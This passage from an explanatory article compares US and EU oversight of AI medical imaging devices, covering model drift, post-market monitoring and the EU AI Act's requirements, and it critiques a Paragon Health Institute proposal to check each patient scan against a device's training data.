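American policy has concentrated on how manufacturers change their models. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a Predetermined Change Control Plan, which describes planned changes, how the company will test them and what effects they might have. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's August 2025 guidance on these plans is not binding, as Afdideh and colleagues note, and it doesn't specify which drift test to use or what loss of accuracy is acceptable.

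Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, but a gradual decline in a model's performance doesn't fit that system. According to a review of 943 reports about AI devices, cited by Afdideh and colleagues, neither covariate shift nor concept drift counts as an adverse event. A model that misses slightly more cancers each month may never produce an event that anyone recognises as reportable.

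In 2024, FDA officials wrote that AI performance "should be monitored in the environment in which it is being used", as PYMNTS's *FDA Calls for Monitoring of AI as Tech Uses Widen in Healthcare* reported. The agency's draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers describe a device's limitations and, where appropriate, a plan for monitoring its performance. In September 2025, the agency asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. None of these documents requires a device to check whether each scan resembles its training data.

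The European Union has binding duties. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, manufacturers must already collect and analyse evidence about their devices after sale, and report serious incidents. The EU AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic imaging software because it needs an independent assessment under the medical device rules:

- Article 13 requires instructions that explain the system's limitations and, where appropriate, what input data it needs.
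- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override it and remain aware of automation bias.
- Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings.
- Article 26 requires hospitals to monitor the system as the instructions direct and, where they control the input data, to ensure that it suits the system's purpose.
- Article 72 requires manufacturers to monitor performance throughout the system's life.

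An out-of-distribution detector could help a manufacturer meet Article 15, but the Act doesn't require one or set acceptable rates of missed cases or false alarms.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due in August 2027, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists two new dates for high-risk systems, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Until then, European hospitals rely mainly on the older device regulation.

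Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that Britain, the EU and the United States all moved more of their oversight from approval to real-world use during 2026. He expects patients to benefit only if authorities enforce the monitoring and someone pays for it.

### A proposal to check each patient against the training data

*Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published by the Paragon Health Institute in May 2026, proposes a voluntary tool called Digital Similarity Analysis, which is the idea closest to Elton's warning light. Paragon is a policy advocate that favours wider adoption of medical AI, and it prefers this tool to mandatory certification or disclosure of training data. The paper contains no experiment.

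Before a doctor used an AI device, the tool would compare the patient's image with the images the manufacturer used to train and test the device. It would combine four measures: similarity to the training images overall, the share of training images that closely resemble the patient's, similarity to the test images overall, and similarity to the nearest test image. If the image was an outlier, the doctor could decide not to use the device, ask for a second check of its output, or use the output with less confidence. The comparison would run at the manufacturer or on a secure server to keep the training images confidential.

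Paragon Health Institute makes a good case against relying on demographic summaries. A training set can include enough women over 70 and still contain no image similar to a particular patient's, perhaps because her hospital uses a different machine. Checking the image itself could detect this. Giving test images more weight than training images also makes sense, because the manufacturer has measured the device's performance on them. But resemblance to a test image is reassuring only if the device was right about that image, which the proposed score doesn't take into account.

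The tool's main weakness is that, as an out-of-distribution detector, it would miss the device's errors on familiar-looking scans. Paragon proposes that the tool use general measures of image similarity so that manufacturers needn't reveal how their devices work. Such measures may respond strongly to a harmless change in contrast and hardly at all to a small lesion. Paragon says that flagging a scan as an outlier does not predict that the device will fail on it, and that researchers must still find thresholds that would justify a warning.

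The doctor's options are also less practical than they look. A second check takes a specialist's time, which the rural hospitals Paragon hopes to help may not have. Treating an output "with lower confidence" requires the kind of adjustment that radiologists made badly in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. A clinic with a slow internet connection might have to wait for the comparison before using the device.

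Paragon also claims that the tool wouldn't need FDA approval because it assesses whether a device is suitable and doesn't make a diagnosis. The FDA might disagree, because US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation, but not software that analyses medical images.

Paragon Health Institute suggests a pilot at the Veterans Health Administration, which serves over 9.1 million people at 1,380 facilities. The pilot would be a fair test if it recorded how often the device was wrong on flagged and unflagged scans, how many warnings were false alarms, and what doctors did after each warning.
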